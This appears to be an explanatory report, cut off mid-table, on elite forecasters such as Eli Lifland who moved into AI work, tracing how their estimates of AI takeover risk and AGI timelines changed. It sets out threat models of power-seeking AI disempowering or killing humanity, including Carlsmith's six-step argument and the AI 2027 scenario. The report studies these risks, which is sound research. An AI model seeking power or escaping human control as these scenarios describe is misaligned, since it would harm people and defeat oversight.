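# Top-ranked forecasters who moved into full-time AI forecasting, and how their risk estimates changed

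## Who are these forecasters, and what are they estimating?

Forecasting competitions ask people to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June, and score them once the outcome is known. Thousands of people take part, on public websites and in research tournaments, and a few finish near the top year after year. Since about 2023, some of these top forecasters have taken full-time jobs in artificial intelligence, where they predict how fast it will advance or try to reduce the danger it poses. Some of their risk estimates are high. Eli Lifland, who has held first place on one of the large American platforms, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 35% in a 2022 post for Samotsvety, a team of top-ranked forecasters.

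People with a record like that have earned some trust as forecasters. How far that trust should extend to their predictions about AI catastrophe depends on what the rankings measure and exactly what each forecaster is estimating.

### How competitions score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. It is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of someone who says 70% on a yes-or-no question when the event happens. The forecast misses by 1 − 0.7 on "yes" and 0 − 0.3 on "no", and the two squares add up to 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. Some statisticians count only one of the two squares, which halves every score, so the University of Virginia Library's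 *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives 0.25 for always saying 50%.

A raw Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company Good Judgment, ranks people by a relative score. For each question, the site subtracts the crowd's median score from the forecaster's and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active prediction. It then adds up the results across questions. If the crowd's median in the example was 0.30 and the forecaster was active for half the days, the question contributes (0.18 − 0.30) × 0.5 = −0.06, where a negative number means the forecaster did better than the crowd. A skipped question contributes nothing, so reaching a top place requires keeping predictions active on many questions as well as being accurate.

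INFER, the platform where Lifland built his reputation, also ranked forecasters by relative Brier score. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. RAND has since shut it down but keeps the final standings in an archive. The archive covers 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy.

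Metaculus, another large public site, instead uses a basic score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, according to its *Scores FAQ*. This heavily penalizes confident errors. A forecaster who put 99% on the wrong answer scores −4.6, and one who put 99.9% on it scores −6.9. Since March 2024, Metaculus has based tournament rankings on the sum of a forecaster's "peer scores", which compare their log score on each question with everyone else's.

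So a top rank on any of these sites means that someone beat the other participants on many questions that have resolved. This is real evidence of judgment, but weak evidence of how well that person can forecast unprecedented events decades away, because nobody has a track record on those. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100, for example, can't earn anyone a good score for more than seventy years, or at all if extinction happens.

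A "superforecaster" is a forecaster certified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research project or by the company Good Judgment, so a high rank alone does not earn the label. Good Judgment asks for "elite accuracy, along with quality comments and collegiality". Writers use the term loosely. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls Lifland a superforecaster, but he is not among the members whom Samotsvety's *Team achievements* marks as certified.

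### Who made the move

This report counts someone as a mover if they ranked high in scored forecasting competitions covering many fields and then took a full-time job focused mainly on AI forecasting or AI risk. Of the four obvious candidates, only one clearly meets this definition.

| Forecaster | Ranking | AI employer | Date of move | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 1st all-time on INFER (February 2024), now 2nd | AI Futures Project | Early 2024 | Yes |
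| Peter Wildeford | 1st of 2,975 in the 2025 ACX/Metaculus contest | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then AI Policy Network | About September 2023 | Yes, though the win came later |
| Nuño Sempere | 2nd all-time on INFER (February 2024) | Sentinel, which covers many kinds of catastrophe | After May 2023 | In part |
| Ege Erdil | Metaculus forecaster, no rank on his profile | Epoch AI | After Epoch's founding | Not shown |

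Lifland's date comes from his interview with Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. In early 2024, he wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development and takeover. He is now a research lead at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it. The scenario's author notes, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, still listed him first on the RAND leaderboard, but the AI Futures Project now lists him second.

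But Lifland had already done a good deal of AI work before early 2024, which matters when comparing his estimates from before and after the move. As an undergraduate, he did research on adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool). He then worked at Ought, a group that applied AI to open-ended reasoning. His Samotsvety profile from May 2023 gives his occupation as "Figuring out what's up with AI alignment", where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

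Wildeford was a data scientist. IAPS's *Peter Wildeford* lists him as a co-founder of both the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Rethink Priorities, a broader research organisation. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reports that the institute began publishing in late September 2023. This is the best available date for his move, but it is approximate because he was also a leader at Rethink Priorities. MATS's *Peter Wildeford* lists him as the current Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for policies to prepare America for superintelligence. His contest win, announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, came about two years after he entered the field. The same post says he regularly finishes in the top 20 or so.

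Sempere was on the same winning INFER team as Lifland and ranked just behind him. In May 2023 he was still an independent consultant. He later founded Sentinel, which Alethios, in *Nuño Sempere*, describes as an early-warning service for pandemics, wars and financial turmoil. He fits the definition only partly, since he works on catastrophe in general, but he is a useful comparison because he had nearly the same rank as Lifland and did not join an AI organisation.

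The documented evidence for including Erdil is weaker. His profile on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, refers readers to his Metaculus account but gives no rank. He worked at the research group Epoch AI, but *Announcing Epoch* does not list him among its seven founders, so he must have joined later.

None of the profiles of the 14 other forecasters on Samotsvety's page shows a move into full-time AI forecasting. They list jobs in finance, biosecurity and data science, or degree courses. Most of those entries date from May 2023, however, so someone may have moved since.

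People often mention Daniel Kokotajlo alongside Lifland because he leads the AI Futures Project. His biography on the project's blog lists an unfinished philosophy doctorate and work at AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and OpenAI. His reputation as a forecaster rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay about AI that held up well, and not on general tournaments. His case therefore can't show what happens when a generalist forecaster moves into AI, but he is relevant here as one of the colleagues a generalist meets in the field.

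That leaves one clear mover and one probable one, which is a very small sample to generalise from.

### Four things a forecaster might mean

Newspapers tend to report "the risk from AI" as one number. At least four quantities hide behind it.

Extinction is the narrowest outcome and means that everyone, or nearly everyone, dies. AI takeover means that AI systems permanently take control from humanity, whether or not people die. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future value, so it would include a takeover that left people alive but powerless in a bleak world. An existential catastrophe can also happen without a takeover, for example if AI makes a human dictatorship permanent.

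A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, not of whether the result will be good or bad. The level varies between forecasts. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. The FTX Foundation, a charity that commissioned forecasts from Samotsvety in 2022, also counted any AI that transformed the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would.

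The estimates also depend on the deadlines and conditions attached to them. The same eleven Samotsvety members gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, and the two estimates are consistent.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Many of the forecasters worked from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report is the clearest guide to how these numbers fit together. Most of the Samotsvety forecasters had at least read it, and the group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings.

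In his report, Carlsmith considered whether what he called APS systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These are AI systems with advanced capabilities that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. He broke the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

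1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
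6. That loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, the six come to about 5%. This was Carlsmith's first answer, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith could truthfully have given a journalist several other numbers from the chain, depending on the question. He put the chance that the technology would be feasible by 2070 at 65%. The first four steps multiply to about 14%, the chance of very costly misbehaviour by AI, and the first five multiply to 5.4%, the chance of a takeover. If he assumed that APS systems will be feasible, the first step would drop out and the chance of catastrophe would be about 8%. The chain does not include extinction, and his figure for it could have been lower than any of these.

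The arithmetic also shows how a change in timeline can change a risk estimate. If the first step rises from 65% to 90% and the other five stay the same, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.1%. A forecaster who made that change would have a higher risk estimate, even though they thought AI, once built, was no more dangerous than before. When a mover's estimate rises, the first thing to check is whether only their timeline has changed.

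### The 2022 baseline and the possible explanations

Lifland's 35% looks high compared with most other forecasters' figures. The standard comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

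Lifland's 35% was for takeover, which people might survive, so some of the gap comes from different definitions. Some also comes from different timelines. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters also gave estimates that assumed AGI by 2070. Under that assumption, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still far below Lifland's figure for takeover.

Forecasting scores won't show which estimate is more accurate any time soon. Even if 2100 passed safely, someone who said 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0018 and someone who said 0.38% would get 0.00003, a difference too small to notice among the ordinary errors in any real tournament.

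The forecasters who moved into full-time AI work give estimates far from those of other forecasters, though both groups have excellent general records. One possible explanation is that they studied AI more closely and changed their estimates because of evidence and arguments about the technology itself. If so, they should be able to name what changed their minds, and good news should sometimes lower their estimates.

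Another is absorption, which means moving towards a view because the people around them hold it, by more than those people's agreement justifies. A forecaster who finds that twenty careful colleagues disagree with them should move somewhat. But the colleagues may have got their view from each other, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions would be. This is why some forecasters report an independent impression, meaning what they would believe from their own reasoning alone, alongside the estimate they reach after considering others' views. This helps, but it doesn't fully prevent absorption, because colleagues also influence which arguments a forecaster hears.

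The last explanation is selection, which doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind. People who already worry about AI are more likely to look for work on it, and more likely to get it. They are also more likely to be noticed afterwards, because a champion forecaster who joined an AI institute and kept estimating 1% would attract less attention. If selection is the explanation, these forecasters' estimates should have been high before they took the job and changed little afterwards.

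All three can apply to the same forecaster, and a single estimate published after the move is consistent with any of them. Telling them apart requires dated estimates from before and after the move, for the same outcome and deadline, with the reasons for each.

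## How did Eli Lifland's estimates change?

Lifland is the only top-ranked forecaster who clearly moved into full-time AI forecasting, and his estimates are also the best documented. In January 2026 he reviewed his old posts, survey answers and Metaculus predictions and listed when he had expected AGI at each date, with his reasons where he could remember them. The list, published in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), covers only timelines. His estimates of AI risk are scattered across forum posts and interviews, and nearly all of them date from the six months after August 2022.

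### Discounting the field in 2021

Lifland began thinking about AGI in 2018 but didn't spend much time on it. By 2021 he roughly agreed with Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, about when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky gave it a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Many people in AI safety expected it sooner, but Lifland didn't adopt their view because he was applying a rule of thumb that people in the field are "biased toward / selected for short timelines", as he put it in the AI Futures Project log.

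So Lifland at first believed the selection explanation himself, and used it to discount the field he later joined. He still had it in mind in September 2022, when he wrote a post arguing that transformative AI was likely this century. In it he noted that Karnofsky expected transformative AI later than almost everyone close to being an expert, and added that there were selection effects in that group. His awareness of the problem makes him a better test of absorption than someone who had never considered it, though many people know about a bias and still have it.

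Lifland doesn't seem to have published a probability of AI catastrophe before 2022.

### Two months on Carlsmith's report

In 2022 Lifland left Sage, a forecasting start-up he had co-founded, and wrote himself a document called "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker". He described the experiment to the researcher Ozzie Gooen in a conversation published in February 2023. He planned to read about AI risk, write down his thoughts and see whether he was any good at it. He was already convinced that AI was the most important problem to work on.

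Lifland had planned to start with a set of debates between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its critics, but Misha Yagudin, a co-founder of Samotsvety, suggested Carlsmith's report instead. They each read a section, wrote up their views and then argued about it for an hour and a half, three or four times a week, for perhaps six weeks. They spent around thirty hours discussing the report. Afterwards they went through the reviews published with it and considered whom they agreed with wherever a reviewer and Carlsmith differed.

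Lifland found the reviews by Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo most compelling. Both reviewers were far more worried than Carlsmith. Soares put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, and Kokotajlo put it at 65%. Lifland had therefore read Kokotajlo's arguments well over a year before the two began work on *AI 2027*.

### The 35% estimate

Lifland published his best-known risk estimate on 1 September 2022 in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book. MacAskill had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. Lifland said he was 90% confident that this was too low, and put it at 35%.

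He got there by going through Carlsmith's six steps with his own probabilities, and with the deadline moved from 2070 to 2100.

| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 | Lifland's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% | Eighty years is a long time to refine methods that already look plausible |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 85% | Systems closer to this type have been more useful so far |
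| Safe systems much harder to build than superficially attractive ones | 40% | 75% | Controlling an agent much more capable than yourself looks very hard |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | If developers deploy one misaligned system, they will probably deploy many |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | Few levels of ability allow a disaster that large but not a takeover |
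| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | Most possible AI goals would leave almost nothing that people value |

The product is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35, nearly seven times Carlsmith's original 5%. Lifland and Carlsmith disagreed mostly about how hard it would be to build safe systems and how likely a serious failure was to become permanent. Very little of the gap comes from timing. If Lifland had used Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility and kept his other estimates, he would still have got 28%. If he had instead used Carlsmith's 40% for both the difficulty of alignment and the loss of human power, he would have got 9%.

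Lifland illustrated the difficulty of alignment by comparing humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. He saw little reason for hope in existing technical work. His biggest hope was that weaker AI systems could help with the research needed to align stronger ones, but he wasn't sure how much they would help. On the loss of power, he followed Soares's argument that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to kill everyone. This leaves only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could terrify humanity without destroying it. Lifland thought a big enough warning might still alert people to the danger, or that killing everyone might turn out to be really hard.

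These reasons are about AI, so they count as learning, but they are arguments rather than measurements. Lifland's 80% for loss of power is his own judgment of Soares's argument, and a reader who finds that argument less persuasive has no experiment to check it against.

Lifland called 35% his independent impression. He kept that estimate after considering the views of people he respected, many of whom were lower and a few much higher. The 35% was not entirely independent, though, because he wrote that he had been moved somewhat by finding his Samotsvety teammates much less sceptical than he had expected. He also wrote that he could see himself ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought, so a later change of five points in either direction would mean almost nothing.

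### Changing only the arrival date

Lifland's timelines later became much shorter, but his six-step estimate gives a substantial risk of takeover even with his earlier timelines. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. He thought in 2022 that his probabilities for transformative AI and Carlsmith's APS systems hardly differed, so two-thirds can replace the 80% he gave APS systems. This lowers the chance of a takeover by 2100 from 35% to 29%. If APS systems are certain to arrive this century, the chance is 44%.

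Moving from his 2021 timelines to complete certainty that AGI will arrive would therefore add only about 15 percentage points to his risk estimate. Someone with his 2021 timelines and his 2022 views on alignment would still have estimated a much higher risk than MacAskill did. Timelines would matter more for an estimate with a near deadline. The chance of takeover by 2035, for example, depends heavily on whether AGI arrives before then, but Lifland's published estimates are for 2070, for 2100 or have no end date.

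The calculation holds the other five steps fixed, even though AI that arrives sooner also leaves less time to make it safe. Two weeks later, in *Forecasting thread* (2022), Lifland asked people how the level of risk varies with the date of AGI, and on 15 September he posted his own answer. He gave a 65% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived before 2025, 60% for 2025 to 2030, 55% for the 2030s, 50% for 2040 to 2060 and 45% for any later date. He didn't define AGI in the post, and a commenter asked what he meant by it.

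He also gave those periods probabilities of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. The average of the risks, weighted by these probabilities, is 50.45%, close to the 50% he had started with. The same probabilities imply a median AGI date of about 2050. If he had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, and changed nothing else, his overall risk estimate would have risen from 50% to 60%.

He explained the gentle slope by saying that extra time before AGI helps in some futures but not in others. He put 10% on alignment turning out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He put 20% on success through hard technical work, where extra years probably help, although a later AGI might also mean less time with systems strong enough to learn from. He put another 20% on success through technical work plus a coordinated slowdown. In that case he was unsure whether a later date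 would help or hurt, since a delay could put less careful people in the lead.

### Did the figure rise after he took the job?

Lifland published estimates of 35% and 50% two weeks apart, but he hadn't changed his mind. The 35% was for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, while the 50% covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and had no deadline. His review of Carlsmith's report, dated 30 September 2022 on his LessWrong profile, added two more estimates with a 2070 deadline.

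| Date | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | 35% |
| 15 September 2022 | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None | About 50% |
| 30 September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 2070 | 30% |
| 30 September 2022 | Any existential catastrophe from AI | 2070 | 35–40% |
| February 2023 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Apparently 2070 | "maybe like 35% or 40%" |
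| 2026 | Death of all humans, if misaligned AI is in control | None | Below 50% |

The "35–40%" that still circulates comes from the February 2023 figure. Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, a copy of Wikipedia's table of such estimates as it stood in 2025, lists Lifland at about 35–40% and cites the conversation with Gooen. Lifland gave that estimate about a year before he started writing the AI 2027 scenario, but the table describes him as "co-author of AI 2027", so readers could easily take it for the opinion he formed while writing it. A list read out in March 2023 on the SSC Podcast (2023) gives his estimate as 35%.

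Lifland's risk estimate for misalignment alone rose slightly over the winter of 2022–23, from 30% to 35–40%. He told Gooen that he might revise the older number "slightly", and that he didn't think much about the specific figures. He gave no reason for the change. A change in his timelines could account for the whole rise, since raising his chance of APS systems by 2070 from 65% to 80% would bring the 30% to 37%, but that is a guess.

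Lifland's estimate was already high when he went full-time in early 2024. He doesn't seem to have published a new probability of takeover since then, so there is no public record of it rising. That counts against the idea that working at the AI Futures Project made him a pessimist. The timing fits selection well, but it also fits the possibility that two months of hard reading in 2022 raised his estimate. The second explanation is complicated by the fact that he was already convinced of AI's importance, and had left his job to think about it, before he opened Carlsmith's report.

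His statements since 2024 are vaguer. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one where companies keep racing, misaligned AI kills almost everyone. When Daniel Filan told him that the team thought this ending was more likely, Lifland didn't object. He also said that on large questions, including misalignment, the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely. This suggests that he considered misalignment more likely than not if AGI came quickly. But this isn't a probability of takeover across all possible AGI arrival dates, so it can't show that his 35–40% estimate has changed.

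The same interview, published in August 2026 but recorded some months before, has Lifland's clearest statement on extinction. He put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, while many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He argued that an AI in full control could move people to Antarctica, say, and lose only a little speed in its industrial build-up. It might spare them because it cares about them very slightly, or as part of an acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, in this case with distant aliens who would want humans spared. But he allowed that an AI might find human bodies a nuisance or a small risk, and kill people after scanning their brains.

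If he still holds 40% for takeover, this puts extinction below 20%. That is much lower than the headline number but still about fifty times the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave for extinction by 2100. His view may also have softened. In 2022 he was 90% confident that the vast majority of misaligned takeovers would cause extinction "or would practically have the same effect". The quoted phrase covers a few human survivors in Antarctica, so his earlier and later statements don't contradict each other.

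### The timeline log

Lifland's timelines have moved much more than his risk estimates, and in both directions. The reasons in this table are his, taken from the log and the 2026 updates, but the categories are not. "Other people" means he gave somebody's opinion as a reason, whether or not it was a good one.

| Date | AGI median | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Karnofsky's view; discounted the field's | Other people |
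| July 2022 | 2050 | Underestimated progress on two AI tests | Evidence |
| January 2024 | 2038 | "Probably" faster progress, such as GPT-4; perhaps Ajeya Cotra's change of view | Forgotten |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | In part, time around people with shorter timelines | Forgotten, partly other people |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early timelines model; high scores on RE-Bench | Model output and evidence |
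| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model | Model output |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI tools can slow programmers down | Model output and evidence |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Interim results from a new model | Model output |
| January 2026 | Start of 2035 | The new model, with adjustments | Model output |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding; some weight on company researchers | Evidence, partly other people |
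| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New ways of extrapolating | Model output |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all authors | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research | Evidence |

The definition of AGI changes slightly over the years. The 2021 and 2022 entries come from statements about transformative AI, while the recent ones refer to what the project calls top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

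Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. His July 2022 revision is the best example in the record of learning from evidence. He and other forecasters had predicted how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. AI did far better than they expected, so he doubled his probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 20% and moved his median ten years earlier.

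Lifland has largely forgotten why his estimate then moved 15 years earlier, from 2050 to 2035. The step from 2050 to 2038 is the biggest in the log before the 2026 updates, and he says GPT-4 probably contributed to it. He may also have been taking in the work of Cotra, an Open Philanthropy analyst who had shortened her own timelines. He remembers only part of the reason for the step from 2038 to 2035, which was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

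That is unusually candid, and it is the closest the record comes to a forecaster admitting that he absorbed the views of the people around him. It doesn't prove that he did, because people with shorter timelines presumably had arguments for them, and a forecaster who hears good arguments every day at work should change his estimate. Still, he remembered being around those people rather than what they argued. The change came within months of his starting work with Kokotajlo, whose median was 2027.

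In January 2024, Lifland's median was 11 years later than Kokotajlo's. By April 2025, Lifland's had moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's one year later, to 2028, leaving a gap of three years. Kokotajlo said his main reason for the change was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed, so each persuaded the other, though not equally. Both medians then moved later, Lifland's by more, and at the start of 2026 they were four years apart.

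Of those 29 years of change, 22 came before Lifland began drafting *AI 2027*. Over his first two years in the job, his median went from 2038 to 2031 and then back to 2035, a net change of three years. If his colleagues were influencing his estimate, they hadn't moved it very far by January 2026.

### What "model output" means

Several steps in the log come from a model that Lifland helped to build. The version published with *AI 2027* started from "time horizons", a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. A system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model extended the trend in time horizons until AI could do all the coding in AI research, then estimated how soon after that AI could do the rest of the work.

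Full automation of coding may be many years off if every doubling of the horizon takes as much progress as the last. If each doubling takes less progress than the one before, growth accelerates and automation comes soon. Lifland told Filan that he had put 45% on each of these trends and 10% on a slowing one. He weighted the first two equally because, although he thought acceleration more plausible, he knew of little data for it and many people disagreed with him. In the later model he put about 90% on acceleration, with a wide spread for how strong it would be, guided mainly by his intuitions about how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one.

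A model like this keeps a forecaster's assumptions consistent and shows what follows from them, but it doesn't provide independent evidence. When Lifland changed his estimates because of model output, he was partly learning what his existing beliefs implied.

He seems to know this, because he has often declined to go as far as the model did. In April 2025 its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland said 2030, because the model might be confused or missing something, and put AGI a year later. His caution proved justified when an outside critic, Peter Johnson, pointed him to problems in the model. Another critic, who writes as titotal, published a long critique. Corrections to the model helped move his AGI median to 2033 that July, and the model that replaced it contributed a further two years.

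In January 2026, newspapers reported the later dates, and some presented them as a change in the danger. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had announced any change in how likely he thought destruction was. Several papers also attributed the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it was based on Lifland's settings.

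### The 2026 updates

Three months later, Lifland's forecasts reversed direction again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from early 2032 to mid-2030. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. His AGI forecast also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033.

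Most of the stated reasons for the change were new evidence. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and the fast trend had continued, so Lifland cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Programmers were also paying for AI coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

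The project also gave one social reason. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respected kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. The forecasters argued in the update that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. The logic is sound, and the forecasters noted that many other researchers expect it later. But the researchers they respect, and those who talk to them in private, aren't a random sample.

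In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a second method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, and calculate when the speed-up will reach the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo, for example, thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On those figures, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo had chosen five months rather than a shorter period partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies.

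Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but his range was very wide, with a 10% point of June 2027 and a 90% point of October 2070. As before, his date for this milestone was later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. The forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but from August they all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This change would tend to make the newer dates look slightly earlier even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology.

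Lifland's largest revision came less than three months later. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a system that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, Lifland had given a 10% chance that an automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by June 2027.

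The main cause was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which meant progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, so its apparent arrival led them to revise their forecasts substantially.

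They then tried several simple extrapolations. Most pointed to a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, but one based on how much company staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the new speed-up, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match an estimate for May 2026 made the median later. These methods aren't independent, since most rely on data from Anthropic.

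The forecasters publicly changed their minds after a measurement contradicted the model, which is learning by any ordinary standard. But the measurement was uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it described its 80% as a guess. The post went out quickly because of the urgency, with a warning that it might contain errors. It gave several possible reasons the old model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

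The November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and warns that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman researcher. Lifland's 2022 answers imply a 60% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives before 2030. However, he gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving that early at the time, and he may have changed his views on alignment in the four years since.

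## Did the Samotsvety forecasters already see high risk in 2022?

On 9 September 2022, eight days after Lifland published his 35%, Samotsvety posted AI forecasts from eleven of its members, including him. Together they put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Most of the eleven worked or studied in other fields, such as finance, epidemiology and business, so jobs in AI can't explain why the figure was so high, though the way the group formed might explain some of it.

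### How the group formed

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Lifland first forecast as a team on INFER, where they won by a wide margin. According to Samotsvety, their relative score in 2021 was −3.26, while the second-best team scored −0.89 and the platform's "Pro Forecasters" −0.27. Over time they invited other people who had very accurate records and left sensible comments, most of them from Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. Four of the eleven who answered the survey are certified superforecasters.

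Lifland wrote that the group chose people mainly for their scores and comments and applied no ideological test. But some strong forecasters joined through friends and acquaintances, and he acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many committed effective altruists regard AI as the greatest threat to humanity's long-term future, and a group recruited purely from a leaderboard would probably have included fewer of them.

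The group had discussed Carlsmith's report at its weekly meetings, but not everyone studied it closely, and some may have only skimmed it or watched his presentation. About five members had some expertise in AI. Carlsmith had first estimated a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. Lifland expected "tons of skepticism" from the group, but almost everyone gave at least 5%, and many gave at least 10%.

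When Lifland mentioned this in his review of MacAskill's book, Peter Wildeford asked in the comments for the group's numbers. The FTX Foundation had separately asked for three forecasts, so Lifland surveyed the members on all five questions at once. Nobody seems to have recorded what the members thought before the meetings.

The group's discussions give members many chances to influence one another. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, sat in on one of its Saturday meetings, and (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future* reprints his account. Each member estimated, in front of the others, the probability that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. Their answers ranged from 8% to 24%. Matthews's own estimate was 5%, which felt "embarrassingly low in this context". Since he felt that pressure as a visitor after a few minutes,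 members could also have felt it about AI after several weeks. Lifland did collect the AI forecasts by survey, which may have reduced the pressure.

### What the survey found

To combine the answers to each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% is 0.111 and 50% is 1. The geometric mean of those two odds is the square root of their product, 0.333, which is a probability of 25%. A simple average of the two probabilities would be 30%. With nine forecasts left, Lifland would have multiplied the nine odds and taken the ninth root.

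To reduce concerns about in-group bias, Lifland also calculated separate results for the five members who had not been "highly engaged" in effective altruism before they joined. Most had barely encountered the movement, and one shared its aims but wasn't involved. The last column below gives estimates of what the other six thought, using a calculation explained later.

| Question | All 11 | Range | The five less engaged | The other six, roughly |
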